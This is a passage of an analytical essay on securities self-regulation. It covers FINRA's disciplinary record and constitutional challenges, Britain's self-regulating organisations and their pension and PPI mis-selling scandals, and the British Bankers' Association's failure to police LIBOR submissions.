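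These results reflect poorly on FINRA, which had records that predicted further misconduct but let many of the people with those records stay in business. Yet the study could not compare FINRA with a government agency doing the same job, so it does not show that the SEC would have done better. The measure of misconduct is also imperfect. It may include weak claims that firms settled because fighting them would have cost more, and it misses cases in which customers never noticed that their brokers had cheated them. FINRA deserves some credit for publishing the records, since the study would have been impossible without them.

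FINRA has since focused on the firms that hire sanctioned brokers. Since 2022, its rules have allowed it to require a firm with an unusually bad record to set aside cash that the firm cannot freely withdraw. Rehiring is still common, however. The Daily Upside's *Why FINRA Might Overhaul Its Arbitration System* (2026) cites research by the asset manager Alpha Architect in which about 30% of sanctioned brokers were still active in the industry within two years. Firms that hired them had a 25% higher rate of later misconduct than firms that did not.

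### Two opposite complaints

Some critics say FINRA is too close to the industry. At a House hearing in March 2026, Representative Lisa McClain, a Michigan Republican, said people who save with a financial adviser are "forced into FINRA's industry-run private justice system". She meant arbitration, in which private arbitrators, rather than a judge and jury, decide a dispute. Brokerage contracts usually require it, and FINRA runs the forum. The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA* reports that customers and other claimants filed roughly 2,600 new cases there in 2025.

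In January 2026, FINRA gave these critics another example by naming Dan Gallagher, Robinhood's chief legal officer and a former SEC commissioner, to its board less than a year after the $26 million fine. Governors do not decide individual cases, and nothing suggests that Gallagher's appointment affected one. Still, a customer who had lost money at a brokerage might reasonably question the appointment.

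Other critics regard FINRA as a private body that exercises government power without accountability. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called it "ineffective, costly, opaque, and largely impervious to reform" in its Project 2025 programme. The president does not appoint FINRA's officers, and Congress does not set its budget. Courts have generally treated it as a private body, so a broker who fears prosecution cannot normally rely on the constitutional right to silence when FINRA questions him, and FINRA can bar him for refusing to answer.

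InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) reports that executives at small firms have long complained that FINRA picks on firms that cannot afford to fight. In 2025, FINRA brought 103 formal actions against firms with 150 or fewer representatives, 27% more than the year before, while its total number of formal actions fell. About nine in ten member firms are small by this definition, so a large number of cases against them is not evidence of bias, but the increase is harder to explain this way.

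McClain's bill would satisfy both groups of critics by moving FINRA's rulemaking, examinations and enforcement to the SEC, but it has made little progress since she introduced it in April 2025. FINRA responds to both complaints by pointing out that the SEC oversees it and that professional staff decide whom to charge. Its defenders add that the SEC could not easily take over thousands of examinations a year, especially after losing hundreds of employees in 2025, and that Congress would have to pay for work that the industry now funds. These are good practical reasons to keep FINRA, but they do not answer the constitutional objection.

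### The private nondelegation doctrine and *Alpine*

The private nondelegation doctrine is the constitutional rule that private bodies may exercise government power only under a public agency's authority and supervision. Two Supreme Court cases about coal show roughly what it allows. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let a majority of producers and miners fix hours and wages for the rest of the industry. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), it accepted a later scheme in which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them. FINRA's rulemaking resembles the second scheme because no significant FINRA rule can stand if the SEC opposes it. Its enforcement is harder to reconcile with the doctrine because FINRA's staff investigate and charge firms without asking the SEC first.

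Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, brought the most important recent challenge. In 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money, partly through a $5,000 monthly account fee, and ordered it to stop. FINRA's enforcement staff later accused Alpine of ignoring the order and sought to expel it through an expedited proceeding. Alpine asked a federal court to halt the case. It argued that FINRA was either a private body with too much government power or a part of the government whose officers had not been properly appointed, as Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* explains.

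The district court rejected both arguments. According to Securities Lawyer 101's *Court of Appeals Partially Rules in Favor of Alpine Securities* (2024), the court held that the constitutional rules on appointing officials did not apply to FINRA because it was private, and that the SEC's power to review every FINRA decision was enough supervision.

On 22 November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reversed part of that decision by two votes to one. It held that Alpine would probably succeed in showing that FINRA could not expel it before the SEC had reviewed the case. The court reasoned that an expelled firm must stop trading at once, so it might be out of business by the time the SEC decided that the expulsion was wrong. It therefore barred any expulsion of Alpine from taking effect until the SEC had reviewed it or the time for requesting a review had run out.

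Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling Continued Challenges to FINRA Authority* stresses that the ruling was preliminary and covered only one penalty in one kind of expedited case. FINRA could go on with the hearing, and the majority did not decide whether FINRA's hearing officers needed a government appointment. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024) notes that the court left Alpine's main constitutional challenges unresolved. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025.

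FINRA could probably adapt to the ruling without much difficulty. If the SEC reviewed every expulsion before it took effect, the delay would matter most when a firm was still stealing from customers, but the SEC can ask a court for an emergency order against such a firm. A ruling that FINRA needed the SEC's permission to investigate or bring charges would be far more serious, because it would remove much of the saving that justifies delegation.

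### The horseracing cases

The main issue in a separate series of cases about horseracing is whether a private body can investigate and charge people on its own. In 2020 Congress gave a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the job of writing and enforcing national rules on doping and track safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a government agency that mainly handles consumer protection and competition, supervises it. Some states and horse owners' groups sued, partly because they wanted racing to stay under state control.

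The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled against the Act in November 2022. The FTC could reject a proposed rule only if the rule conflicted with the Act, and could not rewrite one it merely considered unwise. In the judges' view, that left the Authority in charge. Congress responded within weeks by giving the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules, in language close to that granting the SEC its power over FINRA.

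The amendment settled the argument over rulemaking, and by 2024 the Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits had all accepted that part of the Act, as TrueNicks' *Supreme Court Agrees to Review HISA* explains. They disagreed about enforcement. The Authority can issue subpoenas, search premises, suspend people and fine them, and the FTC reviews a penalty only after the Authority has imposed it. The Fifth Circuit held in 2024 that this gave a private body too much executive power. The Sixth Circuit had reasoned in 2023 that the FTC could use its new rulemaking power to limit how the Authority investigates and punishes people, so the Act was not unconstitutional in every application.

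The Supreme Court suspended the Fifth Circuit's ruling while the dispute continued. On 27 June 2025, it decided *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a case about a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. A private company calculates how much money the fund needs. The Court found this arrangement lawful, by six votes to three, because the Federal Communications Commission, the public agency in charge, kept the power to decide. Three days later, the Court set aside all three horseracing judgments and told the appeals courts to reconsider them in light of that decision.

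The courts split again. The Sixth Circuit upheld the Act on 17 December 2025. On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit once more struck down the Authority's enforcement powers and held that *Consumers' Research* did not change its earlier view, as Foretek (2026) reports in *5th Circ. Says FTC Can't Outsource Horse-Racing Enforcement*. The Fifth Circuit had some reason to distinguish the two cases, because the company in *Consumers' Research* mostly does calculations for an agency that can overrule it, while the Authority's enforcement powers include searching stables.

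By July 2026 the Eighth Circuit had not issued its new decision, and FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) predicted that the dispute would return to the Supreme Court. The Authority meanwhile continues to operate in most of the country. In the Fifth Circuit, according to Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update*, Texas stays outside the scheme and cannot broadcast its races for betting in other states, but Louisiana can because a court order blocks the Authority there.

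FINRA's legal position is stronger than the Authority's because the SEC can bring its own case over the same conduct, take enforcement of a rule away from FINRA and discipline FINRA itself if it performs badly. A Supreme Court decision against the Authority would not necessarily invalidate FINRA's powers, but it would encourage others to bring cases like Alpine's. It would also affect the design of any new statutory body, including one for frontier AI.

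### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

FINRA has been trying for the past two years to make itself less burdensome under a programme called FINRA Forward. Its chief executive, Robert Cook, told an industry conference in 2026 that it had cut one type of request for trading data by 50% and another by 70%, according to Mondaq's *FINRA President And CEO Robert Cook Provides Update On 'FINRA Forward'* (2026). FINRA has also invited comments on nearly every part of its arbitration system. Bracewell's *FINRA Facts And Trends* (2026) reports that one question is whether firms and customers should be able to opt out of FINRA arbitration by contract for some claims.

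FINRA also commissioned an outside review of its enforcement from Troy Paredes, a former SEC commissioner, and the law professor Paul Eckert. Their report of 30 June 2026 made 24 recommendations. Under these, senior staff would approve demands for information, a neutral decision-maker would hear firms' objections to them, and FINRA could no longer investigate some violations more than five years old. National Law Review's *FINRA Considers Substantial Changes to Enforcement Program* says the changes would address many of the firms' longstanding complaints. Several seem fair to the accused, but the time limit is the most worrying for customers, because the odd-eighths convention on Nasdaq lasted more than five years before anyone challenged it.

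In its most controversial proposal, FINRA asked the SEC on 2 November 2026 to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two seats. The new board would have 13 to 20 members, and public governors would hold between 41.7% and 47.4% of the seats, excluding the chief executive's. Governors could serve nine consecutive years instead of six. The audit committee would keep its public majority. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026) reports that FINRA is also seeking release from the commitment on board membership the NASD made in its 1996 settlement.

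FINRA argues that a smaller board with more industry members would be more efficient and better informed, and that the sale of Nasdaq removed the conflict of interest behind the 1996 rules. The second point is only partly right, because dealers' influence over discipline, the other problem in 1996, can arise whether or not the regulator owns a market. FINRA can fairly answer that professional staff now control disciplinary decisions. But the board oversees the staff, and the proposal would also allow industry majorities on the committees that handle nominations, finance and regulatory policy.

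By contrast, the SEC proposed on 20 November 2026 to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders and trades in American shares and options that FINRA and the exchanges run jointly. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* reports that 29 self-regulatory organisations share control of the database, which the SEC says makes it hard to manage, and that annual running costs had reached nearly $250 million before recent cuts. The SEC would pay for the system with money appropriated by Congress. Direct control would let the SEC check on the self-regulators without relying on them for the data, as long as Congress kept funding the system.

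It is less certain whether the SEC has enough people to use such powers. It has lost staff and is short of commissioners. *SEC Changes Quorum Requirements As Peirce Exits* (Corso, 2026) reports that, as Hester Peirce prepared to leave in October 2026, the SEC clarified that a single commissioner's vote is enough to decide enforcement and regulatory matters. One commissioner could therefore approve an industry majority on FINRA's board.

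## Britain's self-regulating organisations, 1986 to 2001

The United States has repeatedly reformed its securities SROs but never abolished them. Britain set up a comparable system in 1986 and replaced it with a single statutory regulator in 2001.

### Why Britain did not create a public commission

Until the 1980s the City of London, Britain's financial centre, largely policed itself. The Stock Exchange drew its authority from the consent of its users, not statute, while securities dealers outside it needed a government licence. Taylor's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* describes how this arrangement broke down. Foreign firms arrived in large numbers after 1979, and the Exchange agreed to drop its minimum commissions and let outsiders buy its member firms. Informal norms had worked among people who knew each other, but many of the newcomers were strangers. The government was also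 selling shares in state-owned companies to people who had never owned any.

After a run of scandals that ended with the collapse of Norton Warburg, an investment manager, the government asked the law professor Jim Gower to review investor protection. Gower had long favoured a British version of the SEC and still called it the ideal, but he thought the City's "rooted opposition to a commission" ruled it out. He proposed a set of self-regulating organisations (SROs) instead. The Department of Trade had itself regulated Norton Warburg, which was also a reason to doubt that officials would do better.

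Ministers took the same view. In October 1984 the trade secretary, Norman Tebbit, told the prime minister that he preferred "self-regulation within a statutory framework", according to a note listed by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation. The Bank of England's *Change in The Stock Exchange and regulation of the City* argued publicly that practitioners would keep the system flexible enough for fast-changing markets. The argument is reasonable, but Gower's account suggests that the City's resistance mattered at least as much.

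### How the two tiers worked

Goelzer (1985), in *Summary of "White Paper" on Reform of Financial Services*, told the chairman of the SEC that the British government planned to make it an offence to run an investment business without authorisation. Under the Financial Services Act 1986, most firms got authorisation by joining a self-regulating organisation (SRO). The SRO checked that a firm was "fit and proper", meaning honest, competent and adequately funded. The firm then had to obey the SRO's rules on matters such as fair dealing, the safekeeping of clients' money and the suitability of its advice. Accountants and solicitors who did some investment work could get a certificate from their professional body, and a firm could also apply directly to the top-tier regulator.

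The top tier was the Securities and Investments Board (SIB), a private company to which the Department of Trade transferred its powers. Its first chairman, Kenneth Berrill, said it would in practice have the powers of an SEC, though many commentators doubted it. The SIB could recognise an SRO only if the SRO's rules protected investors at least as well as the SIB's own. Taxpayers funded neither tier. Firms paid their SRO, and the SIB charged a levy on the SROs and professional bodies, according to Estates Gazette's *What is the effect of the Financial Services Act 1986 on investment*.

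There were five SROs at first, and four after the stockbrokers' and futures dealers' SROs merged. Hansard (1994), the official record of Parliament, gives the number of firms in each in March 1994.

| SRO | Main members | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| FIMBRA | Independent financial advisers | 5,752 |
| SFA | Stockbrokers and futures dealers | 1,306 |
| IMRO | Investment managers, including those of pension funds | 1,144 |
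| LAUTRO | Life insurers and unit trust companies | 613 |

The SIB directly regulated another 67 firms. Because authorisation was compulsory, coverage was far better than the NASD's had been in its early decades, although the Act left out the Lloyd's insurance market. But a firm whose business fitted more than one SRO could choose between them or opt for the SIB, so an SRO that became much stricter than the alternatives risked losing members and their fees.

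### Maxwell and IMRO

Robert Maxwell, who owned the Daily Mirror, treated his companies and their pension funds as a single pool of money. Government inspectors traced loans from the newspaper group's pension fund back to 1985, according to IPE, a pensions magazine. Maxwell later relied on stock lending, in which a fund lends its shares to another firm for a fee. The Guardian reported fears that his private companies had borrowed shares in this way and then pledged them to banks as security for loans. If such a company went bankrupt, the pensioners and the bank would both claim the shares. After Maxwell died in November 1991, £450 million turned out to be missing from the pension funds.

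Two of Maxwell's fund management companies were members of IMRO, which had the right to inspect them and did so. The Independent's *Imro* (1992) prints extracts from IMRO's review of its own work. The review found that staff had generally followed the procedures for visits and returns, but "for much of the time without flair and imagination". They had missed signs of possible trouble and had not connected separate pieces of information. IMRO judged its own work "not good enough". Like the NASD with its quote data, IMRO had access to the evidence but used it poorly.

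IMRO had some excuses. The Independent's *SIB critical of Imro over Maxwell* reports IMRO's complaint that Maxwell's accountants, fund managers and senior employees had been much better placed to see what was happening and had "turned a blind eye". IMRO was also responsible only for fund managers, not for the trustees who were supposed to protect the pensioners. The chancellor, Norman Lamont, acknowledged this limit in Hansard (1992), but said the SIB had found "serious deficiencies" in IMRO's supervision and that uncertainty over trust law had made no material difference to that supervision.

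The SIB considered withdrawing IMRO's authorisation, a step it had never before considered for any SRO. Nisse and Durman (1992) write in *Lamont takes regulators to task* that IMRO was shocked to learn of these discussions. IMRO kept its authorisation. Its chairman had already resigned, and the SIB pressed its chief executive to leave early. Closing IMRO would have left more than a thousand fund managers needing another regulator. The SEC had faced a similar problem with the New York Stock Exchange before 1975.

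The pensioners cared more about who would repay them. The Independent's *City* conceded that a government regulator might well have done no better, but argued that the government would then have been liable for the theft, whereas nobody was liable under self-regulation. The point about liability is doubtful, because Parliament later gave the statutory regulator immunity from most claims for damages. But ministers would have found it harder to avoid blame, and perhaps harder to avoid compensating the pensioners.

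### The Large report

Lamont asked Andrew Large, the SIB's new chairman, to review how the SIB supervised the bodies beneath it. Large's report of May 1993 showed that the SIB had worried about the quality of IMRO's monitoring staff when it first recognised IMRO in 1988. The SIB's own monitoring unit later found weaknesses, but according to Durman (1993), in *Doubts about Imro recalled*, the SIB never worked out how far IMRO's standards had fallen short.

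Durman describes a similar failure at London Fox, a futures exchange whose managers colluded with traders to help launch a contract on property prices. The SIB knew that the exchange had few resources for regulation and that many of its board and members disliked the new rules, but it did not foresee that the exchange itself might break them.

The SIB had the legal power to act, but it depended heavily on what the SROs told it and lacked reliable information about when to use that power. The Independent's *View from City Road* (1993) points out that the SIB's main tool was an annual report in which each SRO assessed its own performance. The newspaper was understandably scornful of the reports' usefulness, and it called the fines "pitifully small".

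Large wanted the SIB to set standards for the SROs, visit them regularly, make sure they enforced their rules, and spend less time drafting detailed rules of its own. IMRO had already begun to rank its members by risk, and it put about 150 of them under closer watch. Large also considered a single statutory regulator but concluded that nobody had made the case for one. Lamont agreed, saying in Hansard (1993) that another upheaval would be costly and its benefits were "far from guaranteed".

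The Independent thought Large had been too cautious, since a single body might respond faster to warnings and use its legal powers more aggressively. It also noted that some banks did not want to join the Personal Investment Authority, the new SRO for retail finance that was about to take over from FIMBRA and LAUTRO. Large did not ask for a change in the law that would have let him force them to join.

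### How employees lost their company pensions

Seven months after Large's report, the SIB published evidence of a problem that affected far more people than Maxwell's thefts. Many British employees belonged to occupational schemes, in which the employer contributed and the pension usually depended on salary and years of service. From 1988 the government let them leave and take out personal pensions, whose value depended on contributions and investment returns. In March 1988 an MP asked what advice the government would give to members of occupational schemes, and the minister, Michael Portillo, replied that it was not for the government to advise individuals.

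Between 1988 and 1994, insurers' salespeople and independent advisers persuaded a great many people to leave good pension schemes or not to join them. Australia's Senate Select Committee on Superannuation, which studied the British case as a warning, wrote that "unrealistic promises about expected benefits" had lured these people.

An invented example shows how large the loss could be. A woman of 55 earns £18,000 a year and belongs to a pension scheme that pays one sixtieth of final salary for each year of service. An adviser persuades her to leave the scheme, and she retires ten years later. The example ignores inflation, pay rises, tax relief and national insurance rebates.

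- If she had stayed, those ten years would have earned her ten sixtieths of £18,000, or £3,000 a year for life.
- Instead she pays the 5% of salary that she used to pay into the scheme, £900 a year, into a personal pension. Commission and charges absorb the first year's £900. The other nine payments grow at 4% a year to about £9,500.
- If every £100 in the fund buys a pension of £8 a year, she receives about £760 a year. She is £2,240 a year worse off, and buying that much extra pension would cost about £28,000.

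Most of the loss is the employer's contributions, which stopped when she left. If her employer had been paying in 10% of her salary, those payments alone would have grown to about £21,600.

The sale brought the adviser at most £900. An adviser on commission who told her to stay where she was would have earned nothing, however good the advice. The customer was also unlikely to complain soon, since she might not discover the loss until she retired, which for younger customers could be decades away.

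### What the SROs missed, and the long review

The rules already required suitable advice. The accountancy firm KPMG examined a representative sample of client files on pension transfers for the SIB, working with FIMBRA, LAUTRO and IMRO. Hansard (1994) records that a large proportion of the files lacked material they should have contained. As the SIB stressed, an incomplete file does not prove that the advice was bad. But an inspector could have found the gaps years earlier, without waiting for customers to retire and complain.

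The SIB had commissioned the study because it had found significant non-compliance among the firms it regulated directly. The SIB had no members to protect, so their breaches of the same rules weaken the simplest explanation of the scandal, that SROs went easy on their own members.

A report for the SIB estimated that firms might have mis-sold personal pensions to as many as 1.5 million people, according to The Independent. From 1994 the regulators made firms review their past sales, starting with the most urgent cases. Because progress was slow, the Treasury published the records of 41 large firms by name. Hansard's *Pensions Mis-selling* shows that by the end of February 1998 these firms had finished about 65% of the cases identified for review, but eight had finished less than half of theirs. The Treasury stopped publishing the figures a year later, when the Personal Investment Authority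 was satisfied with the firms' efforts.

The second phase, mostly for younger customers, had a deadline of 30 June 2002. Hansard's *Personal Pensions Sales* reports that firms had so far reviewed 1,570,079 cases and found losses in 1,099,907, or 70%. The Independent put total compensation at £11.8 billion, which averages roughly £11,000 for each loss. Compliance Monitor's *Pensions review update* gives an official forecast of £2 billion for administering the review.

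Most people received compensation through their pensions rather than in cash. Hansard's *Pensions Mis-selling Compensation* explains that a firm had to offer to put the customer back in the old scheme if it could do so at fair cost, and otherwise had to top up the personal pension. The woman in the example would therefore have had about £28,000 added to her fund. Law Gazette notes that if an employee had paid less into the personal pension than into the old scheme, insurers could count the savings against the compensation, which a court probably would not have allowed.

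Regulators also fined 346 firms that were slow to carry out the review, but the fines totalled £9.6 million, less than a thousandth of the compensation. The compensation was a much heavier penalty, but it came years after the sales, and some of the cost fell on insurers' shareholders and existing policyholders, who had earned no commission on those sales.

### One statutory regulator

On 20 May 1997, less than three weeks after Labour won the general election, the chancellor, Gordon Brown, announced the end of the two-tier system. He told MPs that it was inefficient, confused investors and lacked "a clear allocation of responsibilities" (Hansard, 1997). A strengthened SIB would take over the work of the SROs and the supervision of banks.

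Brown also had a reason for the merger that had little to do with self-regulation. Banks, insurers and securities firms were moving into each other's business, and a bank might answer to five regulators. The Independent reported that ministers played down the link with past scandals, although Brown said he wanted to make another scandal like the pensions one less likely. The merger also replaced several public regulators that had never been industry bodies, so it cannot be read only as a judgement on SROs.

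Brown's opponents and some specialists had doubts. His Conservative predecessor, Kenneth Clarke, objected that banking, insurance and investment needed regulators with different skills, and that Brown had announced a huge change with hardly any detail. In the Bank of England's *Reforms to the UK monetary policy framework and financial services regulation* (1997), the governor argued that success depended on how people managed regulation, not on its structure. Accountancy Age's *Judgement day* (1997) quotes a professor at Reading University who thought the planners had simply taken an ordinary SRO and "fed it on steroids".

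The change took four years. The SIB became the Financial Services Authority (FSA) later in 1997. Until the new law was ready, the SROs' boards kept their legal duties while the FSA supplied the services they needed to carry them out, as the Bank of England's *Financial Stability* explains. The Financial Services and Markets Act received royal assent on 14 June 2000, according to its *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 Explanatory Notes* (2000). It came into force in December 2001, according to Oxera's *Competition Review of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* (2018), which lists the FSA's four objectives as market confidence, public awareness, consumer protection and the reduction of financial crime.

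A retail firm could no longer choose its regulator, and the FSA could fine people for insider dealing and market manipulation without a criminal prosecution. Yet the FSA was the same company as the SIB under a new name. Firms still funded it through fees, although they had lost their role in running it.

### Payment protection insurance

Payment protection insurance (PPI) covers a borrower's repayments if they fall ill or lose their job. Banks and other lenders sold it with loans and credit cards, often to people who did not need it or could never have claimed on it. The National Audit Office's *Financial services mis-selling* (2016) found that firms paid at least £22.2 billion in compensation between April 2011 and November 2015. More than 12 million customers were compensated, and firms continued paying for years afterwards.

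The PPI bill was already nearly double the pensions bill, unadjusted for inflation, and covered about eleven times as many people. Individual losses were much smaller, with average compensation of about £1,850. The comparison is a little unfair to the FSA, because some of the policies predated January 2005, when it took charge of insurance sales. Until then, the industry had policed these sales largely through voluntary codes. But lenders continued to mis-sell PPI after 2005, and Insurance Times' *FSA chairman slams “ineffective” approach to regulation* reports that the FSA's chairman, Lord Turner, conceded that its regulation had been ineffective.

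Sellers of both PPI and personal pensions profited from a sale whether or not the product suited the customer, and the customer could not easily judge it. In both cases, the regulator had to detect misconduct across a huge number of private conversations. Replacing the SROs changed who did the checking and whom they answered to, but not how banks and advisers made their money.

*Does Britain need a financial regulator*, published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, makes the case for private regulation. It argues that statutory bodies have no clear lines of accountability and no incentive to regulate well. An earlier pamphlet from the institute recommended vigorous competition, backed by laws against fraud, in place of detailed rules on selling. The mis-selling of payment protection insurance (PPI) supports the criticism of statutory regulators, but pensions mis-selling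 weakens the case for relying on competition. Competition helps customers who can tell a good product from a bad one, and many pension buyers could not do that until it was too late.

The FSA, a statutory regulator, eventually addressed the cause by banning product providers from paying commission to advisers on new retail investments from the end of 2012. An SRO with advisers on its board would have struggled to pass such a rule, which is perhaps the best practical argument for having replaced the SROs.

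The ban still let advisers charge a customer a fee that was payable only if a pension transfer went ahead. In 2017, when about 44,000 members of the British Steel pension scheme had to decide what to do with their pensions, some advisers steered steelworkers out of secure pensions that they should have kept. By then the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had taken over the FSA's work on market conduct. The FCA's *British Steel Pension Scheme transfers* describes an independent check of the advice given to 262 customers, which found it unsuitable for 166. The 119 who received offers of compensation were due an average of about £162,000. The sample is a poor guide to how common bad advice was in the whole scheme, but the individual losses were severe. People who complained to the FCA about its slow response said that the pensions review of the 1990s should have prepared it. In 2020 the FCA banned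 most fees that depended on a transfer going ahead.

Nobody can say with confidence whether British customers are safer than they were under the SROs. The National Audit Office concluded in 2016 that the FCA could not know whether its work was reducing mis-selling overall, and there is no good measure of mis-selling for the SRO years either. The reforms of 1997 to 2001 also did not end private rule-making in the City, where the British Bankers' Association continued to run LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate used around the world.

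## LIBOR and the British Bankers' Association

LIBOR, the London Inter-Bank Offered Rate, was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from one another without collateral. The British Bankers' Association (BBA), a trade association for banks operating in London, published it every working day. LIBOR dates from the 1980s, when banks that joined together to make large loans wanted a standard rate to charge. A company might borrow at LIBOR plus 2%, so its interest payments would rise and fall with the banks' own borrowing costs.

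By 2012 the BBA was publishing 150 rates a day, covering ten currencies and fifteen borrowing periods from overnight to a year. That year Martin Wheatley, a senior FSA official, reviewed the system for the government. His report, HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012), estimated that contracts worth at least $300 trillion depended on LIBOR. Large bank loans made up only about $10 trillion of this. Most of the rest was interest rate swaps, in which one party pays a fixed rate on an agreed sum, the other pays a floating rate such as LIBOR, and only the difference changes hands. The total is therefore far larger than the money at risk. It is also rough, and other estimates ran as high as $800 trillion. Some lenders also used LIBOR for mortgages and student loans (BusinessLIVE, *UK Supreme Court overturns ex-trader Hayes’ 2015 rate-rigging conviction*, 2025).

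### How one bank could move the rate

The BBA chose a panel of banks for each currency. Just after 11 each morning, every panel bank stated the rate at which it could borrow a reasonable sum from another bank, even if it had borrowed nothing that day. The UK Supreme Court's *R v Hayes; R v Palombo* (2025) describes how the BBA's agent, Thomson Reuters, then ranked the answers, discarded the highest quarter and the lowest quarter, and averaged the rest (eight answers on a panel of 16 banks).

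Suppose 16 banks intend to submit rates a hundredth of a percentage point apart, from 4.21% to 4.36%. A trader at the bank planning to submit 4.25% asks for a higher figure, and the bank submits 4.40% instead.

| | Discarded as too low | Averaged | Discarded as too high | LIBOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers | 4.21 to 4.24 | 4.25 to 4.32 | 4.33 to 4.36 | 4.285% |
| One altered answer | 4.21 to 4.24 | 4.26 to 4.33 | 4.34 to 4.36, and 4.40 | 4.295% |

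Thomson Reuters discards the 4.40%, but LIBOR still rises by a hundredth of a percentage point, because the altered answer has left the middle group and the 4.33% has moved down into it. If the trader is due to receive one month's interest at LIBOR on $15 billion, the bank gains $125,000, and the parties on the other side of the trades lose the same amount.

Trimming limits the damage. A submission of 40% would have had no more effect than one of 4.40%, and the bank that submitted 4.36% could not have raised LIBOR at all. But if the bank that submitted 4.26% had also submitted 4.40%, LIBOR would have risen by another hundredth of a percentage point.

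The Supreme Court's judgment describes a case from November 2005 in which a manager at Deutsche Bank in New York told the colleague in London who submitted the bank's dollar rates that his traders would prefer a higher one-month rate, because they were due to receive interest on about $15 billion. The colleague submitted 4.295% instead of 4.29%. The other seven submissions in the middle group were all 4.29%, so the published rate was 4.29063%. By the same arithmetic as before, the gain was only about $7,800. But a bank could do this again whenever its positions made it worthwhile, and an outsider would have seen nothing odd about a submission of 4.295%.

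Banks also had an incentive to submit false rates to protect their reputations. The BBA published each bank's submission every day, so a bank that reported high borrowing costs looked weak. During the financial crisis, some banks submitted rates that were too low, which became known as lowballing. Traders might want LIBOR to go up or down, depending on their positions, but a bank worried about its reputation always wanted its own figure to be low.

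### Why the association could not police it

The BBA ran LIBOR as voluntary self-regulation, without the statute and supervisor that backed the SROs regulating British investment firms until 2001. The results still affected borrowers around the world who had never heard of the BBA.

The BBA's Foreign Exchange and Money Markets Committee oversaw LIBOR. The BBA did not publish the names of the committee's members, and *The LIBOR Scandal* (2013), a law review article, records criticism of its "lack of transparency". According to HM Treasury, the banks that submitted the rates also played a large part in overseeing them. The BBA was the banks' lobbying organisation. The scheme was even less independent than the NASD of the early 1990s, which was at least supervised by a public agency.

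One subcommittee investigated suspicious submissions and another was supposed to act against the banks responsible. Wheatley doubted that the second had the staff, expertise or penalties to do so. Nobody routinely compared submissions with actual loans, and nobody outside the banks systematically checked their internal controls. Unlike the NASD, which had failed to use the data it held, the BBA could not have obtained most of what it needed. Much of the evidence was in messages between traders and submitters, and the BBA had no legal power to make a bank hand them over.

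The BBA chose the panels, so it could presumably have dropped a dishonest bank. This threat was weak because banks joined voluntarily and gained little from membership, since everyone else could use LIBOR without contributing. The panels had between six and 18 members, so each departure would have made the average less reliable.

Neither submitting rates nor administering LIBOR was a regulated activity under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, so the FSA had no specific rules for either and did not vet the people who did the work. The civil rules on market abuse covered trading on recognised markets, but banks traded most swaps privately. The main criminal offence the FSA could use against misleading statements probably did not apply. General fraud law might have, but another agency was responsible for enforcing it, and no court had tested it on LIBOR.

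Dishonest banks also had little reason to fear losing customers, because every new contract linked to LIBOR made it more convenient for the next borrower or trader to use it. Wheatley found no noticeable decline in its use even after the scandal became public. One bank's cheating therefore did little damage to the other panel banks' business, so they had little shared incentive to police one another.

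### The warnings of 2007 and 2008 and the fines of 2012

The Financial Services Authority received signs of lowballing as the financial crisis developed in 2007 and 2008. The two clearest warnings about a particular firm came from that firm, Barclays, in telephone calls in March and April 2008. The FSA later reviewed its own conduct and concluded that it should have considered the likelihood of lowballing and managed the information better. It said it had fallen short because it was preoccupied with the crisis and because LIBOR was not a regulated activity.

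The first excuse is easy to accept because banks were close to failing, but the second is weaker. The FSA already regulated the banks, and when it punished Barclays in 2012 it relied on general principles of good conduct that had been in force throughout. It therefore had enough authority to ask questions in 2008, but it seems to have had no one whose job was to monitor LIBOR.

Barclays' compliance department heard concerns about LIBOR three times and dealt with none of them effectively, and the bank had no specific controls on its submissions until December 2009. In July 2009, the BBA issued terms of reference that asked each bank to give a fair and accurate reflection of its opinion of its own borrowing costs. The terms made it clearer what banks should submit, but three years later there was still no standard procedure for checking the submissions.

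Regulators in several countries were investigating by 2009, and Barclays was the first bank to settle. On 27 June 2012, the Financial Services Authority fined it £59.5 million, reduced from £85 million because it settled early (*Final Notice*, 2012). Barclays also paid $200 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, and $160 million to the US Justice Department (Financial Services Authority, *Barclays fined £59.5 million for significant failings in relation to LIBOR*).

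The FSA found that Barclays had repeatedly taken its traders' requests into account when submitting rates for LIBOR and for EURIBOR, the equivalent rate for the euro, and had tried to influence other banks' EURIBOR submissions. The FSA and the CFTC (2012) blamed different levels of management for the lowballing. In the FSA's account, senior management worried about press coverage and less senior managers then gave the instructions. The CFTC found that members of senior management had directed the false reports themselves.

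More banks were later fined. BusinessLIVE puts the fines on banks and brokers worldwide at more than $9 billion, and Bloomberg's *Ex-Libor Trader Tom Hayes Wins Bid to Overturn Rigging Conviction* gives almost $10 billion for a dozen firms. Fines that large could plausibly deter a bank, but they came years after the misconduct, and it was public authorities with the power to demand the traders' messages that imposed them.

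### The Wheatley Review and the end of LIBOR

The government commissioned Wheatley's review within weeks of the Barclays settlement. He decided against scrapping LIBOR at once, because replacing it in $300 trillion of contracts risked financial instability and many lawsuits. Most market participants who replied to his consultation also wanted to keep it in some form.

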